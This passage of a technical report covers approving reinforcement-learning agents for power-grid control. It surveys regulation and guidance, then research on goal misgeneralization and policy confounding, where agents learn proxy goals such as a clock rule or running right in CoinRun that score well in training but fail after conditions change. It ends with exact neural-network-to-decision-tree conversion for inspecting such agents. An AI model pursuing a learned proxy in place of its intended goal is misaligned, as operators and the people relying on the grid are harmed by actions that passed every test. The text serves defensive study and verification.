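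The Act allows providers to try a high-risk system in real-world conditions, under a testing plan, before it enters service. By 2 August 2027, member states must also be running at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for developing and testing AI systems.

### Guidance without legal force

Operators outside Europe, and European operators whose agents are not classed as high-risk, have to rely more on guidance. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to consider whether they need AI for the task, test it before relying on it, keep people involved in consequential decisions, and have a way to continue safely when it fails. They treat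 poor explainability as a risk because staff may be unable to diagnose a bad output.

NERC, which develops the mandatory reliability standards for most of North America's grid, has also published a nonbinding white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. The paper presents AI as support for system operators, who remain responsible for decisions.

The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes explainability (how a system produced an output) from interpretability (what the output means for the system's purpose). A dispatcher mostly needs interpretability, while an engineer approving the system needs both. NIST has begun adapting the framework to critical infrastructure in a document it calls a profile.

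In *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025), Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, asks companies to match their governance, oversight and explanations to the risk of each AI use. The guidance creates no new obligations, and companies' existing licence duties continue to apply.

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), from the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, covers engineering in the most detail. The regulators say that the scrutiny an AI system needs depends on the consequences of its failure and how autonomously it acts. Because an AI component's reliability is hard to demonstrate, they rely on the surrounding design to keep its failures tolerable. This comes close to accepting an opaque neural network inside fixed limits, though a nuclear plant has many more independent layers of protection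 than a typical control room.

The texts compare as follows. Agencies revise such guidance, so an approval file should record the edition used.

| Text | Explanation | Oversight and testing | Pass mark for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems only | Required, so that the deployer can interpret the output | Both required | None; the provider sets thresholds in advance |
| CISA and partner agencies | Lack of it treated as a risk | Both recommended | None |
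| NERC white paper | Recommended as an aid to operators' trust | Operator keeps the decision; testing recommended | None |
| NIST framework | A characteristic of trustworthy AI | Both recommended | None |
| Ofgem guidance | Recommended in proportion to risk | Both recommended | None |
| Nuclear regulators' paper | One consideration among several | Both recommended, according to consequence and autonomy | None |

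The numerical limits an approver can use come from older law that was not written for AI. The EU's 2017 regulation on running transmission grids sets a voltage band and requires failure simulations, and both apply whether a person or an agent does the switching. An operator could, for instance, limit the share of held-out scenarios in which the agent may let the voltage leave the band. It should set that limit before anyone sees the results, as Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, because a limit chosen afterwards can be fitted to the agent's results.

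## How training in a simulator produces spurious rules

An agent can stay within a limit the operator set in advance and still have learned a spurious rule. This can happen even when the training software works correctly, because a rule that depends on a statistical coincidence earns as much reward as a sound one while the coincidence lasts.

### How reward selects a rule

A computer program generates a finite number of training scenarios from statistical models of demand, wind, sunshine and faults, and many of the inputs are correlated. Late in the evening, for example, demand falls, solar output is zero, the lines carry less current and the voltage rises. An agent that has to anticipate high voltage could rely on any of these signals, or on the time of day.

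Training does not separate a cause from the things that happen alongside it, because the reward is the same whichever input led the agent to choose the action. A simplified case, with one decision at a time, shows when two policies are impossible to tell apart. Let P(s) be the probability of state s in training, and let D be the set of states in which policies π₁ and π₂ choose different actions. The difference between their expected rewards is

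$$J_P(\pi_1)-J_P(\pi_2)=\sum_{s\in D}P(s)\,\big[r(s,\pi_1(s))-r(s,\pi_2(s))\big]$$

The states in which the policies agree cancel out. If training never visits a state in D, every P(s) in the sum is zero, and the two policies score exactly the same however badly one of them would do there. They can also tie if their mistakes cost the same overall. The real grid has its own probabilities, Q(s), and with those in place of P(s) the same sum can be large. (With sequences of decisions the formula gets more complicated, because each policy's actions affect which states come next.)

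When two rules earn the same or nearly the same reward, something else determines which one the agent learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute for the intended goal if the substitute is simpler to learn or brings reward more often. A rule based on the hour of the day may be simpler to learn because the hour is a single clean number, whereas the physical cause of a high voltage is spread over many loads and line flows.

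### A rule that reads the clock

Suppose an agent decides at each step whether to absorb reactive power, which it should do if and only if the voltage would otherwise exceed its upper limit (an overvoltage). Of the 10,000 training steps, 1,250 fall between 21:00 and midnight. Overvoltage occurs in 1,225 of those steps and in 88 of the other 8,750. The rule "absorb reactive power after 21:00" is then right in 9,887 steps (1,225 where it absorbs and 8,662 where it doesn't), and it catches 1,225 of the 1,313 overvoltages.

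Some years later, rooftop solar has moved most overvoltages to midday. The panels supply much of the local demand, so the high-voltage lines carry little power around noon. Another 10,000 steps contain 25 overvoltages inside the evening window and 1,225 outside it.

| | In training | After the growth of rooftop solar |
|---|---|---|
| Overvoltages, 21:00 to midnight | 1,225 in 1,250 steps | 25 in 1,250 steps |
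| Overvoltages at other times | 88 in 8,750 steps | 1,225 in 8,750 steps |
| Steps in which the clock rule is right | 98.9% | 75.5% |
| Overvoltages the clock rule catches | 93.3% | 2% |
| Steps in which never acting would be right | 86.9% | 87.5% |

The clock rule's score falls to 75.5 per cent, which is lower than an agent that did nothing would now get. It misses 1,225 overvoltages, and in another 1,225 steps it lowers a voltage that was fine.

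Held-out scenarios would not have revealed this if the same program had generated them. Another 10,000 steps would also have their overvoltages late in the evening, and the rule would again score about 98.9 per cent, give or take 0.1 of a percentage point, or somewhat more because neighbouring steps resemble each other. Testing on a million steps would make the estimate more precise, but the score would be just as misleading.

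Reading the rule might not reveal its weakness either, because it looks sensible. Demand falls at night, lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, and operators normally absorb it then. The rule agrees with the engineer's experience because both come from the same kind of grid. To find the weakness, the engineer has to ask what makes the rule true and how long that will last. Leaving the clock out of the agent's inputs would not necessarily solve the problem, since the agent could infer the hour from demand and solar output.

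The example somewhat understates how well reinforcement learning might do. The clock rule makes 113 mistakes in training, and an agent with an accurate and timely voltage measurement could avoid them and earn more reward. But if the agent has to act before the voltage rises, it needs a forecast, and a forecast from loads and flows might make just as many mistakes. Once the agent has learned the clock rule, it makes an error it can learn from in only about one step in ninety. It could also learn a mixed rule, absorbing reactive power after 21:00 or at any hour if the voltage is already high. That agent would do better in every test. After the change, it would respond to the midday overvoltages, though perhaps late, but it would also keep absorbing reactive power every evening for no reason.

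### Regularities in the scenarios

Spurious rules can come from misleading patterns in the scenarios, errors in the simulated physics, or the agent's own behaviour, which can make inputs move together when they otherwise wouldn't.

Some regularities in the scenarios are pure chance. Suppose a rare fault occurs in only five training scenarios, the right response is sometimes A and sometimes B, and the agent also receives 200 irrelevant yes-or-no inputs. The chance that a given input matches the right response all five times is 1 in 32, so about six of the 200 will match by chance. Held-out scenarios usually expose rules based on these matches, provided the fault occurs in them. Other regularities, like the evening overvoltages, come from how the program builds every scenario, so held-out scenarios repeat them and don't expose the rules based on them.

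The best-known demonstration of a built-in regularity comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication with 100,000 training levels, reports that the agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. Most of the coins it picked up seem to have been lying in its way.

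The training levels differed in nearly everything except the position of the coin, so their number was a poor measure of their diversity. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level eliminated the failure. But a little variation is not always enough. In a maze game in which a mouse has to find cheese, agents trained with the cheese near the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the region containing the cheese was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds that randomising the training environments, the standard remedy, can still produce agents with the wrong goal.

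It is also hard to say exactly what such an agent has learned. The CoinRun agents might have learned to run to the right or to run to the wall. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times. Yet the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. Because two parts of the same agent had learned different wrong things, a grid operator shouldn't treat an agent's own estimate of how well it is doing as a check on its actions.

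In Pong, a simple video version of table tennis, the misleading cue is the opponent's paddle. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) described an agent that beat the built-in opponent over 95 per cent of the time and had probably overfitted to it. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) suggested that agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to where the ball was. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues tested this directly in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). The built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay, and the correlation between the heights of its paddle and the ball was 0.996 over 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle the steadier signal.

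In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues trained agents to play Pong for 20 million frames, with three random seeds for each type of agent. The ordinary neural-network agents averaged 16.4 points, where 21 is a perfect score, a human gets 14.6 and random play gets −20.7. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the scores fell to the level of random play. This is a harsh test, because the networks had never seen a screen without an opponent and might have failed for that reason alone. Agents also did worse in a fairer test, where the opponent stayed visible but stood still after returning the ball.

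The researchers found the rule by reading decision trees that they had distilled from some agents' policies. One tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the neural networks had raised no suspicion, since they highlighted the ball along with both paddles. The readable agents had learned the same bad rule as the opaque ones, so readability exposed the problem but did not prevent it. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the readable agents' inputs and trained them again, the new agents averaged 17.5 points in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against an invisible opponent. Because the two rules performed almost equally well in the training game, the researchers could not have used the scores to tell which rule an agent was following.

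Blüml and colleagues have since looked for the same weakness across many games. They altered the games in ways that should make them easier or at least no harder, such as stopping the traffic in a game about crossing a road. About 130 people practised the original games and then played the altered ones, and their scores rose on 13 of the 15 games compared. IMPALA, the most robust of the neural-network agents, lost more than half of its score on 10 of the 15. Blüml and colleagues picked these 15 partly because most agents did worse on them, so the figures don't show how common such failures are, but they do show that the problem is not limited to Pong. Agents with decision-tree policies did better, losing less than 30 per cent on nine games, but they too did badly on many changes to the rules of play.

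### Errors in the simulated physics

A simulator can also model an action's effects incorrectly. The size of the error is a poor guide to the harm, because training searches a very large number of actions for those that score best. The agent avoids a useful remedy if the simulator makes it look worse than it is, and favours any action that the simulator makes look better than it is. For example, if the simulator sets one line's thermal limit 10 per cent too high, an agent that has learned to relieve neighbouring lines by shifting power onto that line will look efficient in every scenario, including held-out ones, because they all use the same wrong limit.

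*Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that was trained in a simulator and then used on a tokamak, a device that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The controller worked on the real plasma, so a policy learned in a simulator can work on a real machine. But its designers had to keep it out of regions that the simulator was known to represent poorly, and engineers can do that only for weaknesses they know about.

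Grid engineers know of at least one such weakness in the standard test bed, which simulates the grid in five-minute steps. The Iberian grid's separation from its neighbours took 24 seconds and would fit inside a single step. An agent trained there has no experience of events on that timescale, and its score doesn't measure how it would handle them.

### Correlations that the agent creates

Even with correct physics and well-chosen scenarios, the agent can produce a misleading regularity by settling into a routine. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. In one example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the entrance to a maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the other end. The reward is +1 for the right goal and −1 for the wrong one. The signal appears only at the entrance, so at first the agent has to remember it. Once trained, the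 agent always takes one route after a green signal and another after a purple one, so it can work out the goal from its position and forget the signal.

This rule works very well as long as the agents keep to their two routes. The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip from one route to the other, and they could no longer choose the correct goal.

The formal definition compares observing something with bringing it about. Let Φ(s) be the part of state s that the agent actually uses. A policy π confounds it if, for some state and action,

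$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or if the same inequality holds for predictions of the next state. The left side is the reward to expect when the agent finds itself in Φ(s) by following its own policy. On the right, "do" means that someone sets Φ(s) to that value from outside, so the calculation has to include every state that shares the value, even those the agent never visits. For an agent standing at the green goal, the left side is +1, because it only ever gets there after a green signal. The right side can be +1 or −1.

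Suau and colleagues tested two training algorithms in three small mazes, with ten random seeds. PPO, which learns only from its current policy's recent experience, at first improved in both the original and the altered mazes. As it settled on a route, its performance in the altered mazes fell while its training score stayed high. DQN, which stores and reuses past experience, did well in both. But in the icy maze, its performance also fell when it kept only the last 10,000 steps instead of 100,000, because all the stored experience eventually came from nearly the same policy. More training can make an agent worse at anything outside its routine without lowering its training score. Random disturbances during training helped in the icy maze but were not always enough.

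In one of the three mazes, the agent could see everything it needed at every step, but it still learned to ignore an input because that input never changed along its usual route. An agent controlling a power grid could likewise ignore important measurements, even if it is supplied with all of them.

The same could happen on a power grid. An agent might always split substation 8 when line 11 nears its limit, which relieves the line. In training, line 11 is then never near its limit while substation 8 is split, so the agent can learn to ignore the line's loading in that configuration. If a dispatcher later splits the substation for maintenance while line 11 is heavily loaded for some other reason, an agent that has learned this will do nothing. If a tree made from a grid agent tests switch positions, the agent may have learned a rule like this. Such rules also make human override less of a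 safeguard than it seems, because a dispatcher who overrides the agent puts the grid into a state that the agent would not have reached by itself.

It is unclear how often this happens outside small mazes, and Suau and colleagues leave that question aside. They cite earlier studies in which agents relied on timers, their own posture or their previous actions to choose what to do next. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, also cites several studies that have reported the effect.

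### Equal scores, different rules

An operator who trains ten agents that all score about the same cannot safely treat them as interchangeable. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

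One of their illustrations is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. The early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days, but also if β = 0.45 and D = 4. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but in the standard equations the first epidemic peaks with about 30 per cent of the population infected and the second with about 12 per cent. Because the early data can't distinguish the two versions, the result depends on where the fitting procedure happened to start. This happens even though the simulator's equations are exactly right.

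Large neural networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. All 100 scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on the standard test. The researchers also used a harder test that penalises the common shortcut of assuming that sentences with many words in common must agree. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.07, which is close to zero. In another experiment, 1,000 versions of a genetic model for predicting eye pressure did about equally well on British patients but varied far more on patients from other backgrounds, with a rank correlation of 0.135 between the two groups.

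The hospital case studied by D'Amour and colleagues most closely resembles the clock rule. The models predicted acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients. Doctors diagnose the condition with a blood test that most patients routinely have in the morning, while patients who need closer monitoring may also have it at other times. A model can therefore learn from the hour of a test as well as its result, and hospitals can change when they run tests. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models with similar accuracy and concluded that the training did not determine how much a model relied on such signals.

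Underspecification differs from cases in which the best-scoring model has to use a misleading feature. For example, a system for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Retraining it on the same data would probably reproduce that fault, whereas an underspecified procedure produces different faults each time. An agent's rule of acting by the clock could be either kind of fault. It would recur if the hour told the agent something that no other input did, but would appear in only some training runs if loads and flows were just as informative. An operator could get some indication of which kind it is by training several agents with different random seeds and comparing what they do in unusual states.

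D'Amour and colleagues also argue that a stress test result applies to one trained model, not to the method that produced it. If so, a grid operator that retrains its agent every year could not rely on last year's test results, even if the data and code had barely changed. The paper's evidence is about models that make predictions. The problem may well be worse for control agents, because each action changes the next state and small differences can add up.

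Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which cue an agent learns to follow when several would work. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some of them in two stages with a different object each time, and then gave them a choice between two objects in 276 test environments. A simple ranking of the objects predicted which one an agent would prefer in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape generally counted for more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a similar maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. The preferred cue evidently depends on details of the set-up, and an engineer's intuition is unlikely to predict it well.

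Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when they were unrelated to the new goal. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent relied on it more heavily and learned less about whatever was new. If grid agents behave similarly, an operator who retrains a clock-rule agent on data with midday overvoltages may get an agent that handles those overvoltages but still absorbs reactive power every evening. Brown and Young used coloured shapes in a deliberately simple maze, so their results may not carry over to grid agents, but they are a reason to check a retrained agent for its old rules.

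### The evidence from power grids

No published case seems to demonstrate that a grid-control agent learned a spurious rule, so the evidence for grids is indirect. The conditions that produce such rules are all present in grid control, and the rules turn up readily in games and mazes, where researchers can test for them by moving the coin or hiding the opponent. The lack of documented cases is only weak reassurance, because hardly anyone has been able to look for one. Eric Veith told the University of Oldenburg's magazine that field tests on a real grid are hardly feasible at present.

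*Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It took agents trained with PPO and made the loads more erratic without retraining the agents. Agents using uncorrected load forecasts then failed early in 10 per cent of runs, whereas practically all runs had lasted to the end before the change. But the main cause was apparently bad information about the loads rather than the agents' rules. The gap in reward between agents with uncorrected forecasts and agents with corrected ones grew from about 90 to 206, while the gap between agents with corrected forecasts and agents with the true loads stayed at a little over 50. A drop in performance under new conditions is therefore not enough to prove that an agent learned a spurious rule, and someone still has to find out what the agent was relying on.

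Veith's group has at least read its agents' rules. In one exercise, it used a street in Vienna where many residents own electric cars and plug them in at about the same time after work. An opposing agent learned to exploit this pattern to attack the simulated grid, and the operating agent had to learn a defence. The team then examined the defence as a decision tree and found that it made sense. This is good evidence against a nonsensical rule, but weaker evidence against one like the clock rule, which also makes sense. If cheaper electricity at night persuaded the residents to charge their cars after midnight, a defence built around the early evening would look just as sensible but protect the wrong hours.

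## Converting the agent's network into an exact decision tree

Veith's group can read its agents' rules by converting each agent's neural network into a decision tree that gives the same output for every input. Logemann and Veith named the algorithm NN2EQCDT, for "neural network to equivalent compressed decision tree".

### Why a network is also a tree

The conversion works on networks of ReLU units (rectified linear units), a very common type of artificial neuron. Each unit adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit therefore acts as a yes-or-no test of whether the total is above zero.

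Once the answers of all the units are fixed, only multiplication by constants and addition remain, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula. Let x be the list of measurements, W₁ and b₁ the weights and constants of the first layer, and W₂ and b₂ those of the second. Let a be the list of first-layer answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The sums that the second layer tests are then

$$z_2=W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(a)\,(W_1x+b_1)+b_2=\big[W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(a)\,W_1\big]x+\big[W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(a)\,b_1+b_2\big]$$

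The term diag(a) multiplies each first-layer sum by its answer, which removes the units that are off. The first square bracket contains the weights on the original measurements, and the second contains a constant. A test deep inside the network therefore becomes a test on voltages or line loadings, with weights that depend on the combination of earlier answers. NN2EQCDT works through the layers in this way and gives each neuron its own level of the tree.

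Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, which holds the linear formula for the output. Each test along the path splits the state space along a flat boundary, so the states that reach a leaf form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. These regions don't overlap, and together they cover every state. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) contains a theorem that a single-output network and its tree give the same output for every input.

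These tests are harder to read than the ones an engineer would write. An engineer might check whether line 11 is above 0.9, while a test in a converted tree can combine every measurement the agent receives, each with its own weight.

### A clock rule in four leaves

A small constructed network shows what a reviewer can learn from the tree. It controls reactive power and has two inputs. The first, x₁, is the voltage's deviation from its nominal value, so 0.05 means 5 per cent too high. The second, x₂, is the hour divided by 24, so 21:00 is 0.875. The network has two ReLU units and one output:

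$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-0.03),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_2-0.875),\qquad y=-4h_1-8h_2$$

A negative y means absorbing reactive power, which lowers the voltage. Two tests with two answers each give four leaves:

| Voltage more than 3% too high? | Later than 21:00? | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | −4(x₁ − 0.03) = −4x₁ + 0.12 |
| No | Yes | −8(x₂ − 0.875) = −8x₂ + 7 |
| Yes | Yes | −4x₁ − 8x₂ + 7.12 |

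At 22:48, x₂ is 22.8/24 = 0.95, and if the voltage is normal, the output is −8 × 0.95 + 7 = −0.6. At noon, with the voltage 5 per cent too high, the output is −4 × 0.05 + 0.12 = −0.08. The agent therefore absorbs 7.5 times as much reactive power at 22:48, when the voltage needs no correction, as it does at noon, when the voltage needs lowering. For the output to reach −0.6 at noon, the voltage would have to be 18 per cent too high.

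The formula −8x₂ + 7 also has no voltage term. If the voltage were 10 per cent too low at 22:48, the output would still be −0.6, and the agent would push the voltage down further. A reviewer can see this from the formula without running any scenarios. They would have had little warning from the training score, because a rule based only on the clock was right in 98.9 per cent of the training steps counted earlier.

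The tree shows that the agent relies on the clock, but an engineer has to decide whether that is a mistake, because operators normally absorb reactive power at night. The missing voltage term is stronger evidence against the rule than the hour term is. A real agent's clock rule might also be much harder to recognise. If the agent had no clock and inferred the hour from demand and solar output, the formula would contain small weights on many loads and generators, and no term for the hour.

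### Removing branches that no state can reach

Each additional unit could double the number of leaves, but many combinations of answers are impossible. Suppose the network had a third unit that switches on after 22:48. Three tests give eight combinations, but two of them require the time to be both later than 22:48 and no later than 21:00, so the tree has only six leaves.

Nobody could spot such contradictions by eye among hundreds of weighted sums. NN2EQCDT finds them with linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Before adding a branch, the algorithm collects all the tests on the path into one system of inequalities, Ax ≤ b, and gives a solver this problem:

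$$\min_x\ 0\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax\le b$$

The solver only has to find a state that satisfies every constraint, since there is nothing to minimise. If no such state exists, the algorithm leaves out the branch and everything below it. The group's first version used a general logic solver for these checks, but Logemann and Veith switched to linear programming because it is more efficient.

Engineers can also constrain each measurement to its known range, such as 0 to 1 for x₂. This removes more branches, but the tree is then guaranteed to match the network only for inputs within those ranges. If a faulty sensor reports a value outside its range, the pruned tree may give a different output from the network.

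Simple ranges also include some physically impossible states. For example, they allow full solar output at midnight, because each value is possible by itself. A reviewer may therefore spend time on an alarming leaf that the grid can never reach, and nothing in the tree marks that leaf as unreachable.

### Why the tree can still be enormous

According to *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (2024), a network with d units in a single hidden layer becomes a tree with 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes before any pruning. The tree for the two-unit network above has seven nodes (three tests and four leaves), and ten units would give 2,047. The number of nodes also doubles with each added unit when there are several layers. The agent that Dmitruka and Freivalds trained has 512 hidden neurons, so if they are ReLU units, its unpruned tree would have about 10¹⁵⁴ leaves.

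How much pruning helps depends heavily on the number of measurements the network takes as input. With two inputs, each first-layer test is a straight line across a plane, and 256 lines divide a plane into at most 32,897 regions. With ten inputs, 256 tests can create up to about 3 × 10¹⁷ regions. Even the small grid in the standard test bed has 20 line loadings, in addition to measurements of generators, loads and switch positions.

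In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) proved that the size of their pruned tree grows only polynomially with the width of the hidden layers, whereas earlier exact methods had exponential growth in the worst case. However, the exponent in their bound is the number of inputs times the number of layers. The bound also contains a factor of 2 raised to the number of actions, which is about 10⁶⁶ for 219 switching actions. A real tree could be far smaller than this upper limit, but the theorem gives no practical assurance for an agent with that many actions.

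### Faster conversions

The method of Chang and colleagues suits agents that choose from a list of actions, as most agents on the standard test bed do. The network calculates a score for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. After all the ReLU tests on a path, every score is a linear formula, so comparing two scores is one more linear test. The algorithm keeps splitting the set of states that follow the path until each part has a single action with the highest score throughout. In the paper's small example, a network with one hidden unit and three actions becomes a tree with three leaves. Two leaves select action 1, the other selects action 3, and no state leads to action 2. An approver could use such a tree to list the switching actions that an agent will never take.

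Chang and colleagues tested the conversion on two standard tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill (two inputs) and balancing a pole on a moving cart (four inputs). Every conversion took less than 60 seconds. The trees grew faster for the pole task, which the researchers attribute to its extra inputs.

The researchers wanted the trees for formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a property holds for every state in a stated range. The tree made verification up to 21 times faster for the car but only up to twice as fast for the pole. Long sequences of decisions remained difficult, even though both problems are tiny compared with a grid. When the researchers tried to verify a whole run of the car in one proof, the solver needed more than 60,000 seconds for runs longer than 38 steps with the one-unit network. The equivalent tree raised that limit to 64 steps. For the pole, the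 solver failed beyond ten steps with every controller.

Engineers at Germany's Fraunhofer IPA and their partners reduced the cost in another way. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, present an algorithm called RENTT that builds only the branches that a given set of training data reaches. They compared it with an older exact algorithm, ECDT, on three small classification datasets:

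| | RENTT | ECDT |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of running time with number of neurons, n | n^1.3 to n^1.5 | about n^19 |
| Growth of memory use | n^1.7 to n^1.9 | about n^8.7 |
| Estimated time for 10,000 neurons | 3 to 30 minutes | about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years |
| Estimated memory for 10,000 neurons | 31 to 630 GB | at least 2 × 10²³ GB |

Doubling the network would multiply ECDT's running time by about half a million and RENTT's by less than three. The figures for 10,000 neurons are extrapolated from smaller networks because the workstation, with 96 GB of memory, could not run ECDT on large ones.

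The saving has a drawback for approval. Linear programming removes a branch only if no state could reach it, whereas RENTT also leaves out branches that are possible but don't occur in the data. If an engineer converted the clock-rule network using data with no overvoltages before 21:00, the tree would lack the leaf −4x₁ + 0.12, which shows how weakly the agent responds at noon. Logemann and Veith used exact conversion to avoid such gaps. An engineer can at least detect the gap when an unfamiliar state has no branch to follow, and can then add the missing branch from the network's weights. A tree trained to imitate the agent would give an answer in that state whether or not it was right.

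A fast conversion does not make the result readable either. Monke and colleagues describe their trees as about as complex as the networks, and they summarise each leaf by its weights. They call the weight of a measurement its effect, and the weight multiplied by the measurement's current value its contribution. These numbers are exact but need careful interpretation. At 22:48 with normal voltage, the hour has an effect of −8 and a contribution of −7.6, but the output is only −0.6. The constant of 7 accounts for the difference, because the formula counts the hour from midnight and the unit switches on only at 21:00.

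An approver with a large tree would do better to search it by computer than to read it. A program could list every leaf in which the hour has a large weight and the voltage has none, or every leaf in which the agent absorbs reactive power while the voltage is low. In the worked example, the first search would return only the leaf −8x₂ + 7. However, someone has to think of the right pattern to search for.

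Conversion also covers only the network, which may not be the whole agent. The best agents that Zetto and colleagues trained also search ahead, and a tree made from the network would not show how the search uses the network's output. If the network has smoothly curved units instead of ReLUs, an engineer can replace each curve with straight segments, but the tree is then approximate and, as Monke and colleagues warn, the number of regions can rise sharply.

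### Finding a way around many dimensions

Even one leaf can be hard to understand if its region has slanting sides in ten dimensions. Logemann and Veith therefore calculate the largest box that fits inside the region, which gives a separate range for each measurement, such as the voltage at one bus (a connection point in the grid). An engineer can then see that the leaf's formula applies whenever every measurement is within its range. The box leaves out the region's corners. In their two-dimensional illustration, it fills 59.4 per cent of the region, and Logemann and Veith acknowledge that the boxes are significantly smaller than the regions.

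They also draw a graph in which each dot is a region and a line joins regions that touch. A system's state usually changes only a little between decisions, so it tends to move from a region to one of its neighbours. The thickness of each line shows how much the two regions' formulas differ, to help engineers find places where the agent's behaviour changes suddenly. The measure is 1 − |cos α|, where α is the angle between the two formulas' lists of coefficients, including the constants.

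This measure can miss changes that would worry an approver. Suppose the output is x₁ on one side of a boundary and −x₁ on the other. The coefficients point in opposite directions, so cos α is −1, its absolute value is 1, and the measured difference is zero. Yet the agent's response to voltage has reversed. The measure also ignores steepness, so it treats 4x₁ and 400x₁ as identical. Comparing the weights directly would catch both cases.

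### The Oldenburg grid experiment

Logemann and Veith applied the method to a simulated medium-voltage grid, a standard model from CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers. Several solar plants feed this grid. Without control, the voltages eventually breach the scenario's limits of 0.8 and 1.2 times the nominal value, and the simulation switches a bus off. The researchers trained a very simple agent to keep the voltages near nominal. It reads the voltage at ten buses and sets the active and reactive power of one solar inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the grid. (Active power is the kind that does useful work.)

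The agent's tree has only two nodes, and almost all the simulated states fall into the region of one of them. In practice, the policy therefore consists of two weighted sums of the ten voltages. Their weights are:

| Bus | Weight for reactive power | Weight for active power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.019 | −0.005 |
| 2 | 0.018 | −0.006 |
| 11 | 0.018 | −0.004 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.007 | −0.006 |
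| 7 | −0.001 | −0.004 |
| 9 | −0.006 | 0.013 |
| 4 | −0.010 | 0.009 |
| 6 | −0.010 | 0.001 |
| 10 | −0.013 | 0.003 |
| Sum | 0.030 | 0.003 |

The inverter is on bus 5, which has the highest weight for reactive power. Logemann and Veith conclude that the agent has learned to identify its own bus, as a conventional controller does when it adjusts an inverter's reactive power according to the voltage at the same bus. They also consider the second-highest weight, on bus 2, notable because that bus is close to the transformer and strongly influences the other voltages.

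The weights don't support this conclusion well. Bus 5's weight is only 0.001 higher than those of buses 2 and 11, the smallest difference that three decimal places can show. If the weights had nothing to do with the inverter's location, bus 5 would still come first about one time in ten. For active power, bus 9 has the highest weight, and bus 5's is −0.005. The inverter's location is also in some doubt, because the paper's text places it on bus 5 but its chart of the setpoints labels it bus 4. If it is on bus 4, the agent gives its own bus a reactive-power weight of −0.010.

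A more basic problem is that the ten voltages rise and fall almost together. When they all change by the same amount, the effect on the output depends only on the sum of the weights. Moving 0.009 of weight from bus 5 to bus 4 would therefore leave the agent's behaviour nearly unchanged, yet bus 5 would no longer rank first. Training did little to favour one way of dividing the weight over another, so the individual weights may mostly reflect the network's random starting values.

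The agent also hardly reacts to any voltage. Over the two simulated days in the charts, voltages vary between about 1.03 and 1.11 times nominal, but the reactive-power setpoint stays between 0.735 and 0.743 MVar (megavars, the unit of reactive power), a range of about 1 per cent. The active-power setpoint stays between 1.8685 and 1.8688 MW. An inverter with two fixed settings would do almost the same thing, and the paper gives no figure for how much the agent improved the voltages.

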